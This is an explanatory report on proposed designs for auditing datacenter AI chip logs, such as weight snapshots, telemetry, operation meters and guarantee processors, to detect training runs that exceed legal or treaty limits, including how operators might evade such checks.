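# Auditing AI chip logs at datacenter scale to detect prohibited training runs

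## What the audit must show and who takes part

A chip-log audit is a proposed way to check whether anyone has used the chips in a datacenter to train an AI model larger than a law or treaty allows. Each chip records its activity, the owner passes the records to an inspecting body, and the inspectors test whether any are missing or false. Nobody runs such an audit today. So far there are only published designs, some small experiments and many calculations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early and detailed design (Chinchilla is the name of a language model), and its outline is a good guide to the whole problem.

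A datacenter full of AI chips is hard to hide. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the buildings and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require the owners to produce logs of how they have used the datacenters. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because a company training a model to read X-rays and a criminal group training one to hack banks need the same chips in the same racks. Shavit writes that their work differs at most in "the code and data they use". He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different arrangement, bomb material. States kept the centrifuges legal and sent in inspectors.

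So the chip operator has to prove that no forbidden run took place, and Shavit proposes doing this by accounting for what the chips did instead. The operator also has to do this without revealing its models or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of verification, which must not compromise a system's security or its owner's proprietary information.

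### Training runs, FLOP and a few tools

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. A large training run repeats this thousands or millions of times. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them across many chips, which must then exchange results at every update. This requires specialised chips with very fast links between them, and a large run uses hundreds or thousands of these chips at once for weeks or months. Gaming cards can do the same arithmetic, but their links are too slow to train large models efficiently.

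People measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The usual estimate for training a language model is six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit lists it at 3.14 × 10^23.

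A verifier who cannot see the model can estimate the total training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Shavit puts the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common datacenter chip, at 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take about 3,600 chip-days, and a projected trillion-weight model from the same paper, which needs 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 1.5 million.

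The audit designs also use some standard tools of computer security. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over a hash today and keep the file private, but cannot later pass off a different file as the original. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the published key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

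Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device underneath the programs its owner loads. A manufacturer can build a chip that refuses any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. A verifier could try to use this to keep logging code running on hardware someone else owns. Nvidia has already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

### The verifier and the operator

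The verifier checks compliance. The operator, whom Shavit calls the "Prover", owns or runs the chips and has to show compliance. Shavit considers two such relationships between verifier and operator.

In the domestic case, a regulator oversees companies. It can fine them, prosecute them and make them keep records, as financial firms already must for transactions. In the international case, a state or a treaty body checks another state and has no courts to enforce the rules. The arrangement holds because both sides want it. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

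The international case is also much harder technically. A government can have its own hackers attack the chips, or collude with a chipmaker to produce firmware with a hidden way to turn logging off. It can also order several firms to lend a few chips each to one run, so that no single firm's share looks large. To address this pooling, Shavit proposes treating all operators as one very large operator, which requires many more inspections. Shavit says less about firmware with hidden defects, noting only that verifiers will need more confidence in the firmware when the operator is a powerful state.

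*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) focuses on rival states. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. The paper proposes a system that engineers could quickly retrofit to existing datacenters, whereas Shavit's design relies on chips with the right security hardware or a companion processor that has it.

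### Why random checks can be enough

Shavit assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that is willing to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant. The designs target such operators because honest ones don't need to be audited, and an audit won't deter those who don't care about being caught.

The assumption matters because it lets the verifier get by with spot checks. A simple sum, which is not Shavit's, shows why. Say a violation brings the operator a gain G if it stays secret and a loss L if the verifier finds it, and the verifier finds it with probability p. Cheating pays only if

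(1 − p) × G > p × L.

At p = 0.9, the figure in Shavit's worked examples, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. The verifier can reach about this probability without watching every chip, provided the operator cannot predict which chips the inspectors will select, because a run on thousands of chips gives them thousands of chances to select one it used. The sampling formula, given later, determines how many chips they must inspect. Shavit argues, by analogy with financial audits, that refusing an inspection must count against the operator. Otherwise, the operator would refuse the inspections likely to expose a violation.

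The assumption looks weakest for states. A government that expects a decisive advantage from the finished model might accept exposure, especially late exposure. Shavit's examples aim to catch a run within 30 days of its end, when the weights already exist and anyone who holds them can copy them undetectably. A verifier can detect a run earlier by aiming to catch runs at a fraction of the real limit and sampling on a rolling basis, but catching smaller runs takes more inspections.

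Technical analysis also can't settle how much risk of a missed violation is tolerable. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a number of yearly inspections in mind. The War on the Rocks essay describes both numbers as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection.

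### The chain of guarantees

Shavit's design works as a chain of five steps.

1. The verifier knows of every chip that could take part in a large run. Only a few companies make such chips, so Shavit proposes tracking them from the factory onward in a registry. If this fails, the operator trains on unlisted chips and passes every later test, since those tests cover only the listed ones.

2. Each chip occasionally logs what it is doing. At random moments the firmware computes a hash of the piece of the model in the chip's memory, a weight snapshot. If the chip does not log, an inspector can open a guilty chip and find nothing. If the operator can foresee the moment of logging, it can load a harmless set of weights just beforehand.

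3. The operator reports these logs to the verifier, together with hashes of the training records that explain them. A training record is the code, settings, ordered data and saved weights from which someone could repeat the run. An operator who withholds the reports from a forbidden run gets past this step, and only the next one will expose it.

4. The verifier physically inspects a random sample of chips. Inspectors check the serial number, compare the chip's own log with what the operator reported, and look for tampering. This step is there because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, though seldom without leaving damage. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, the commentary on a draft treaty, has the same worry about remote monitoring: current technology probably contains flaws that would let chip owners bypass it. Without inspections,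 or with too few, the verifier is taking the operator's word.

5. The verifier tests whether the training record would really have produced the snapshot in the log. If it would, the verifier can examine the record and see whether the run broke the rules. If the test is weak, the operator can cover a forbidden run with the invented history of a permitted one.

An unlisted chip is the worst of these failures because it leaves no trace inside the audit, so someone has to discover it by other means. Withheld reports and tampered chips at least leave evidence that an inspector can find. The fifth step has the least settled engineering. It depends on a new variant of proof of learning, the research problem of how someone can show that they carried out a given piece of training. Shavit does not present the scheme as ready to build, and accepts that if the open problems can't be solved, it will need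 a different design or weaker guarantees.

### What kinds of rule it could check

An operator who has to produce authentic training records discloses a run's whole history, so the verifier can check more than the run's size. Shavit lists properties of the data (such as whether a language model's training text contains code for cyberattacks), the settings (such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward), and the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities. A rule could combine these, for example by requiring a model that has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning on writing code to stay below score Y on test Z.

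Governments could use the same auditing system to enforce rules of very different strictness. They might only ask developers to report large training runs, or they might ban some runs or require approval for them. They might instead require developers to add safety training to any model that would otherwise pose a severe accident risk.

A plain FLOP limit is the easiest rule to check, because the number of chips and the hours they ran already cap the total. The other rules all depend on the fifth step, since an auditor can't learn anything about data or settings from a chip count. Choosing where to set any of these limits is a separate problem. Shavit concedes that we can't yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the known relations between training compute and model performance.

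### What the scheme leaves out

The audit does not cover small training runs, including most fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further. Shavit acknowledges that small models can do serious harm, for example in drones used for terrorism. The audit also deliberately excludes consumer chips, because enforcing rules on them would require surveillance of people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Finally, the audit cannot do anything about a model that already exists. Its weights can circulate in secret, and consumer hardware may be enough to run it, since running a model takes far less communication between chips than training one.

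Some datacenter chips also escape monitoring. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the scheme needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Those chips set a minimum size for the runs that the audit can reliably detect. Other chips do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that apart from training, so some fraction of chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor, which is a large concession.

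### Law, proposals and pledges in December 2026

US federal policy used to set a FLOP threshold for reporting training runs but no longer does. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. It did not limit the size of runs, and it relied on companies' own declarations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). His June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework for models that pass a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability, regardless of their size in FLOP. It expressly authorises no mandatory licensing.

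The treaty proposals go much lower than 10^26. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft for a coalition under American and Chinese leadership, would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Models already in public use are over the upper line: they put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They call verification practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That is true of the frontier and much less true at their own limits, as Shavit's figure for the H100 makes plain:

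| Rule | FLOP | H100-days at full speed | H100s needed to get there in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring starts | 10^22 | 116 | 4 |
| MIRI draft, ban starts | 10^24 | 11,600 | 390 |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^26 | 1.16 million | 38,600 |

Real training runs do not reach a chip's full speed. Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed in their cost estimates, which would double the chip counts here, while newer, faster chips would lower them. Either way, a verifier enforcing the 10^24 ban has to look for runs that use hundreds of chips, rather than tens of thousands. The draft deals with this partly by moving existing chips into monitored facilities, which is much more intrusive than reading logs.

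The closest thing to an outside audit with a deadline is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies, with SpaceX now representing its subsidiary xAI, agreed to hire by 31 December an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

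Under the published wording, these auditors' remit does not cover compute use. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause under which the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern what models can do in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and whether they break into systems they should not touch. The published commitments do not mention chip inventories, FLOP or the size of training runs. Nvidia's firmware would have to do the logging on its chips, but its signature changes little because it took on the same model-safety duties as the other signatories. A company could still choose to open its compute records to its auditor, but it would have hired that auditor itself.

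## Choosing what each chip records

An auditor can test only what the chips have recorded, so the choice of what to log limits what an audit can prove. A useful log has to connect a chip to a training run, take little computing time, and keep the operator's models and data private. No log available on today's hardware does all three. Weight snapshots connect a chip to a training run most firmly, but they need firmware that no chipmaker offers. Routine readings such as power draw are already available and take little computing time, but they do not identify the model. A count of operations can be compared directly with a FLOP limit, though an operator can falsify the counters on current chips. Network taps and company job ledgers, which record activity outside the chip, can supplement any of these.

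### Weight snapshots

Each chip used in a training run holds an up-to-date share of the model's weights, which are the run's latest result. Shavit therefore proposes that each chip log its share.

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of raising an interrupt, a signal that briefly freezes the chip's work.
2. The chip sends a copy of its weights to its host, the ordinary processor that manages it. The operator keeps this copy in its own long-term storage.
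3. The firmware computes a hash of the same region of memory.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip that no other program can alter. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
5. Later, the verifier can ask for the weights behind any hash, and only the true copy will match.

Storing the hashes on the chip suits a secure datacenter with no outside connection, but an inspector has to visit to read them. If the chip sends the hashes to a server instead, the verifier gets them immediately, and an operator who blocks the message also stops its own chip from running.

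Each chip has to record its weights at random moments, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The verifier's server could pick the moments, but its signal would have to cross the operator's network, and the operator could delay the signal until it had swapped the weights. Shavit leaves this problem open.

One chip's share is enough to identify a run because there are so many possible shares. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a share of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values. Its value depends almost entirely on the run's settings, random seed and data order, so two different runs have practically no chance of producing the same share. The verifier can't work backwards from the share to the run, or tell how many other shares there were, so it has to ask the operator for a training record that would have produced the share. Shavit thinks it plausible,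 but does not prove, that a cheating operator could not construct a second convincing record.

The hash itself reveals nothing about the weights. The main drawback is that the other chips in a synchronised run may have to wait while one is frozen. A rough calculation suggests that this delay matters only for very large runs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts an H100's link to the wider network at 128 gigabytes per second. At that speed, copying a full 80-gigabyte memory takes about 0.6 seconds. Shavit's examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten days. A run on 4,000 chips would then stop 400 times a day and lose about 0.3 percent of its time, while a run on 100,000 chips would stop 10,000 times a day and lose about 7 percent. The operator would also have to store up to 3 terabytes per chip per year.

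Shavit leaves two gaps in the design. The first is that the firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and different training programs put them in different places. The operator could state the location, and the chip could log that region along with the compiled program it was running. An auditor would later match the program to the operator's source code and check how it allocates memory. But operators may refuse to show their source code, so this check would need some privacy-preserving procedure. A more invasive option is to have a server that the verifier trusts check and sign every program before the chip will run it, much as Apple does for iPhone apps. That would establish where the weights are, but it would also let the verifier block any program the operator wants to run.

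The other gap is that training is hard to tell from unrelated work such as climate modelling, which leaves no weights to log. Shavit suggests that the makers of compilers for non-AI programs could sign their output, or that every chip could save snapshots of its memory and code for someone to classify afterwards. Chips that serve a finished model to users are easier to handle, because the firmware can take a snapshot of that model's weights too. Operators might get an exemption for chips used in education and small-scale research if those chips have restricted links to other chips, but Shavit offers no way to confirm afterwards how a datacenter had wired them.

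Some of the parts needed to take snapshots already exist. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia's chips contain a small management processor with full access to the memory controllers, so it could in principle take the snapshots, but Nvidia would have to write and sign the code. A third party could instead plug a device into the server and read the chip's memory directly, but a skilled attacker might be able to fake what the device reads, and Nvidia's current confidential computing mode blocks such reads. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) classes snapshot-based proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

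### Routine readings

Chips already produce telemetry, which datacenter staff use to spot faults and overheating. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second:

- power draw, in watts
- temperature
- the clock speed of the computing units
- the clock speed of the memory
- the share of time in which the chip was running any program
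- the share of time in which it was reading or writing memory
- the amount of memory in use
- the rate of data going out over the link to the host
- the rate of data coming in over that link

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, and collecting them did not measurably slow the chip. Recording nine four-byte numbers a second produces about 3 megabytes per chip per day, which is trivial to store.

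Together the readings show how hard a chip worked and how its activity varied over time. Training has a recognisable pattern, partly because computing the corrections to the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards, and Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier that usually recognises it. But the readings don't identify the model being trained. A verifier who finds 1,000 chips training for a month can't tell from telemetry alone whether they worked on one large model or fifty small ones, and so can't tell how much computation went into each model, which is what a FLOP limit restricts.

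Rahman and Tajdari describe the readings as privacy-preserving because none of them involves weights, data or settings. This is mostly fair, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite earlier experiments in which a program on the same machine used power and energy counters to work out a model's architecture and settings. A firm might accept that risk with its own regulator, but a state would probably want to know how much the once-a-second readings reveal before sending them to a rival.

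An auditor who wants more detail can use a profiler, a tool engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia's Nsight Compute reads dozens of counters for each small program (or "kernel") the chip runs. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That figure comes from a study of models answering queries. The study's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses the counters to check claims about a model's size, and its tests use claims a quarter above or below the true size. The counters give far more detail than the nine standard readings, but no operator could train under continuous profiling. Even profiling 1 percent of the work would lengthen a job by 12 to 53 percent.

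Detailed counters also raise the privacy problem, because they can show which application is running. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025) addresses this for chipmakers who want performance data from their customers. The system adds up encrypted counter readings, so chip designers get the combined statistics without seeing any one user's data. Davies tested it on 32 GPUs with 154 applications. It fits an audit poorly, because an auditor needs to know what particular chips did, and the combined statistics hide that.

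An operator with full control of the software can also falsify any telemetry. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant circuits and verified monitoring firmware that would prevent this do not yet exist. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for signals that could remain reliable even if the chip and host are untrustworthy. They use timing and memory measurements that correlate with real computing activity, which are harder to fake than numbers in a file. Kimpson and colleagues object that the probes still run on the operator's own hardware.

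### Counting operations

The most direct log for a FLOP limit would be a meter that counts operations, as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Ansari compares three ways to build one:

- **Many small blocks across the chip.** Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until someone supplies a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat them one by one, but they lie exposed across the chip's surface with no single protective shell.
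- **A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure.** This is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip to pass all its data through the guard.
- **The performance counters already on the chip.** This costs least. Ansari also rates it weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can reach the counters and engineers designed them for debugging.

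Ansari reports that no functional prototype of a governance-grade meter exists. One estimate in the survey is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter and another four years to get it into enough chips, so a project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

In a cooperative setting, though, existing counters already work as a meter. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers, estimate how much of a chip's capacity a job uses from two numbers:

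utilisation = (share of cycles in which the matrix units are busy) × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

The matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, do nearly all the arithmetic in training. If they are busy in half of an H100's cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, utilisation is 40 percent. The chip's peak is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A thousand such chips would reach the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 29 days.

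The counter-based utilisation estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true value at least 99 percent of the time for isolated matrix multiplications on the H100, after a correction for the padding that the chip adds to awkward sizes. Across 608 real training jobs, it differed from the utilisation that the training software reported by an average of 6.2 points, when average utilisation was about 25 percent. Part of that gap came from errors in the software. One job on 288 chips reported 54 percent utilisation while the counters gave 26 percent, because the software had mistakenly overcounted the model's operations about threefold. A regulator who relies on companies' own FLOP declarations should expect errors of this size even from honest firms, and can use the counters to find them.

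The counters record how long the matrix units are busy but not which number format they use, an omission that matters more to an auditor than to an engineer. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 200 trillion operations per second in the TF32 format, 400 trillion in 16-bit and 790 trillion in 8-bit, so an operator who misstates the format could understate its operations by a factor of two or four. The counters also include work that the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token leaves out, such as results the chip recomputes to save memory. A rule would have to specify which total it limits.

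Could a verifier avoid the chip's own counters and put a trusted meter on its power cable? Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit total work. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is against an operator who wants to hide something. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, the location of the data and the voltage. A cheat can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. As a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format, the energy limit on hidden work is

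h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + E ÷ (r_hidden × C).

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy per declared operation. r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and C is the chip's full capacity over the period. More hidden work can go undetected when there is more declared work or more uncertainty about the energy it uses. The hidden work must also fit into the chip's spare time, but more operations fit if they use a faster number format. An A100, the H100's predecessor, runs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it can do as many 8-bit operations in half a day of spare time as 16-bit operations in a full day.

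With the energy use that Kimpson and colleagues measured on A100s, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the declared format. This bound assumes that every unknown takes the value that most helps the cheat, which may not be possible on real hardware. Still, a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent of capacity. The bound fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions. A power meter is therefore a poor log on its own, but it is a fairly good check on a declaration that the verifier can also test in other ways.

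### A separate processor that watches the chip

Petrie and Aarne give a fuller design for the guard processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). The design has a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip, and an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. In the most secure version, everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The verifier then needs to trust only a small device with a published design, and can treat the AI chip as a black box.

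Petrie and Aarne call the simplest use of the device "Transparent Logging and Auditing". It stores hashes of Shavit's random memory snapshots in secure hardware. It can also record which kernels the chip ran and which other chips it communicated with. In an audit, the operator supplies the full snapshots, along with the code and input data to show how each one led to the next.

This produces the most detailed log and exposes the most. Auditors would see how the operator builds its models, and skilled engineers might need a long time to check that nobody had disguised a forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs sealed unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or releasing them after a delay, when the secrets are worth less. Both suggestions protect the operator but delay detection. The guarantee processor could instead check the rule itself and release only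 a signed certificate, but this requires software that can automatically judge whether a workload follows the rule, which is much harder than recording the workload.

One chip produces a manageable amount of data, but a whole cluster produces too much to handle in one place. Petrie and Aarne assume ten kernels per second per chip and one kilobyte to describe each, or 10 kilobytes per second. With 100,000 chips on one job, the combined record grows by a gigabyte every second. With a million, it grows faster than a solid-state drive can write.

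A FLOP limit needs much less data. A count for each chip is not enough, since the limit applies to a run and a run uses many chips, so Petrie and Aarne have the guarantee processors keep a shared tally:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a table with the count of every chip whose work could have influenced that data.
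3. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own table and, for the rest, keeps the higher of the two counts.

The table prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed along only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, so the total is 3,000. For a million chips, the table takes up about 30 megabytes.

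An operator could still try to hide operations from the tally by stopping a run, saving the weights and loading them into a fresh session as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could vouch for the hash of all imported data, or the device could delay its use. If sessions stopped at 10^26 operations and each import was delayed by three months, a run of 10^27 would take at least 30 months. The scheme assumes that each device has a correct count of its own chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, kernel code or power use, so the errors in those sources carry over into the tally.

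FlexHEG is still at an early stage, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention only measures power. They estimate that if manufacturers built the device into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. Retrofitting existing chips could be faster, for example by replacing the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the datacenter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

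### Which log suits which operator

| Log | What it shows | Cost to the operator | Secrets exposed | On today's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshot | A fingerprint of one training run | Brief pauses; storage | None from the hash; more if the verifier asks for the record | No |
| Nine standard readings | How hard and in what rhythm the chip worked | None measurable | Few | Yes, but easy to forge |
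| Detailed profiling | Individual kernels; bounds on model size | Jobs take 13 to 54 times as long | Many | Yes, but impractical |
| Existing performance counters | Approximate operations, if the number format is known | Negligible | Few | Yes, but easy to forge |
| Tamper-resistant meter | Operations per chip, or per run with a shared tally | New hardware | Few | No |
| External power meter | A loose limit on operations | A meter on each supply | Few | Can be added |
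| FlexHEG activity log | Snapshots, kernels and communication | New or retrofitted hardware | Most | No |

If the regulator broadly trusts a domestic operator, it is sensible to start with the standard readings and existing performance counters. They cost almost nothing and can reveal honest mistakes of the kind Pedersen and colleagues found. Forging them across thousands of chips would require many employees to stay silent, and any of them could go to the authorities. Ansari also recommends adapted counters for cooperative domestic providers. The regulator still couldn't tell from these readings and counters which chips worked on the same model, so it would have to rely on the company's job records or require snapshot firmware once a chipmaker offers it.

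A rival state could forge all of these readings, and its employees might have nobody they could safely tell. The verifier therefore needs a recorder that the operator does not control, so Ansari favours the enclosed guarantee processor for international verification. It should record weight snapshots, because a hash ties a chip to a particular run without revealing the model, whereas few governments would let a competitor read a full activity log. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of development, and argue that more physical access for inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology. A treaty that came into force before the guarantee processor was ready would have to depend on that access. Inspectors would need power meters that they control, and declared work would have to be re-run to make the meter readings useful.

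## Collecting reports from a whole datacenter

The verifier can use a chip's log only after the log leaves the chip, and the operator normally owns every cable and computer along the way. To address this, the published designs have a hash of the data sent promptly to the verifier as a commitment, while the operator keeps the full data.

How well this guards against tampering depends on where the hash is computed. If the chip computes and signs it, the operator's other computers can block a report but can't alter it. If a central server at the site computes it, the operator can alter the data first and commit to the altered version.

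### From the chip to the verifier

Each report originates on a chip that the operator owns but whose firmware the chipmaker controls. When a chip breaks down, its unsent readings can be lost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have almost 50 interruptions a day. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of a computing centre in Göttingen, examined seven GPU failures and had complete telemetry for only five. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates a problem for auditors. Honest gaps tend to coincide with breakdowns, so an operator can stage a breakdown to explain a deliberate gap.

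The report then passes to the host computer. The operator runs the host's software and can delete, delay or edit anything that the chip has not signed. Where Shavit's design uses a companion processor, the host itself would have the security hardware and manage the logging. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that the Summit supercomputer instead took its readings from a small management computer on each server's board, separate from the main processor. This separation makes it harder for a user's program to interfere, but the operator still administers the management computers.

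A site collector gathers the reports from all the hosts. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes how the Polaris supercomputer sends readings over a shared message system to a permanent database outside the machine. The operator also controls the collector, and a fault in it can lose the reports of thousands of chips at once.

The commitments travel off-site over a link that the operator could cut, or claim that someone else had cut. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* does not specify where the verifier's end of this link should be, but mentions a station inside or next to the datacenter as one possibility, which would mean less cable to guard.

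The full data stays in the operator's archive. Disks sometimes fail, and an operator with something to hide could discard incriminating data and blame a disk failure. The MIRI paper therefore treats missing data as a failed check, just like data that does not match its hash, so an honest operator would need backup copies.

### What datacenters already collect

Large computing centres already run most of this chain routinely for their own purposes. Summit collected power and temperature readings every second from 27,756 GPUs and 9,252 CPUs. The resulting 460,000 values a second reached analysts after an average of 4.1 seconds. Polaris samples its GPUs every five seconds. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) studied a month of records from Perlmutter, a supercomputer that reads the counters on each of its 7,168 A100s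 every ten seconds. Fewer than 0.0001 percent of the readings were physically impossible, such as a chip busy for more than 100 percent of the time, so healthy equipment produces very few obvious errors.

Nvidia offers a similar service, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners and tenants of its datacenter chips. An open-source program on each host sends readings on power, temperature, use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the program by default sends data every minute, retries a failed transmission up to three times and keeps 24 hours of data on the machine. Each transmission covers only the previous minute unless the operator changes the setting, so if every retry fails, that minute's data probably never reaches the cloud. The service also uses attestation once a day to check that each chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.

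None of these systems was built to resist tampering by its own operator. Perlmutter's administrators can change the sampling rate, though its users can't. Fleet Intelligence lets the operator leave out metrics, disable individual monitors and turn off attestation, and Nvidia documents a command that disconnects a machine altogether. These controls are reasonable in a product Nvidia describes as "opt-in, customer-installed", because the operator is the customer. A verifier could reuse much of the software, but would need some way to stop the operator from changing the settings.

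Auditors would also have to filter the data differently. Cankur and colleagues discarded readings that matched no job, as well as jobs that lasted less than three minutes, were run by staff or barely used the GPUs. These exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary scientific work. In an audit, however, activity with no matching job is among the most suspicious things a log can contain, and staff accounts are an obvious place for an operator to hide a run.

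### Mixed chips and clocks that disagree

Most large sites contain several generations of chips, and the same reading can mean different things on each. If a newer chip and an older one are both busy half the time, the newer one does far more arithmetic. Even chips of the same model can differ. Some of Perlmutter's A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory and others have 80, and Cankur and colleagues had to infer each chip's memory size from the identifier of the machine that held it. An auditor shouldn't have to trust the operator's machine names and would want to look up each chip's serial number in the chip registry instead.

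*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and found that the reported power changed only 10 to 50 times a second, however often a program requested it. This is fast enough for a log that records one value a second, but it misses brief bursts of activity. The energy counter on Perlmutter's chips counts from the last time someone reloaded the driver, the software that controls the chip, so subtracting January's total from February's could give a meaningless answer. Nvidia's service offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

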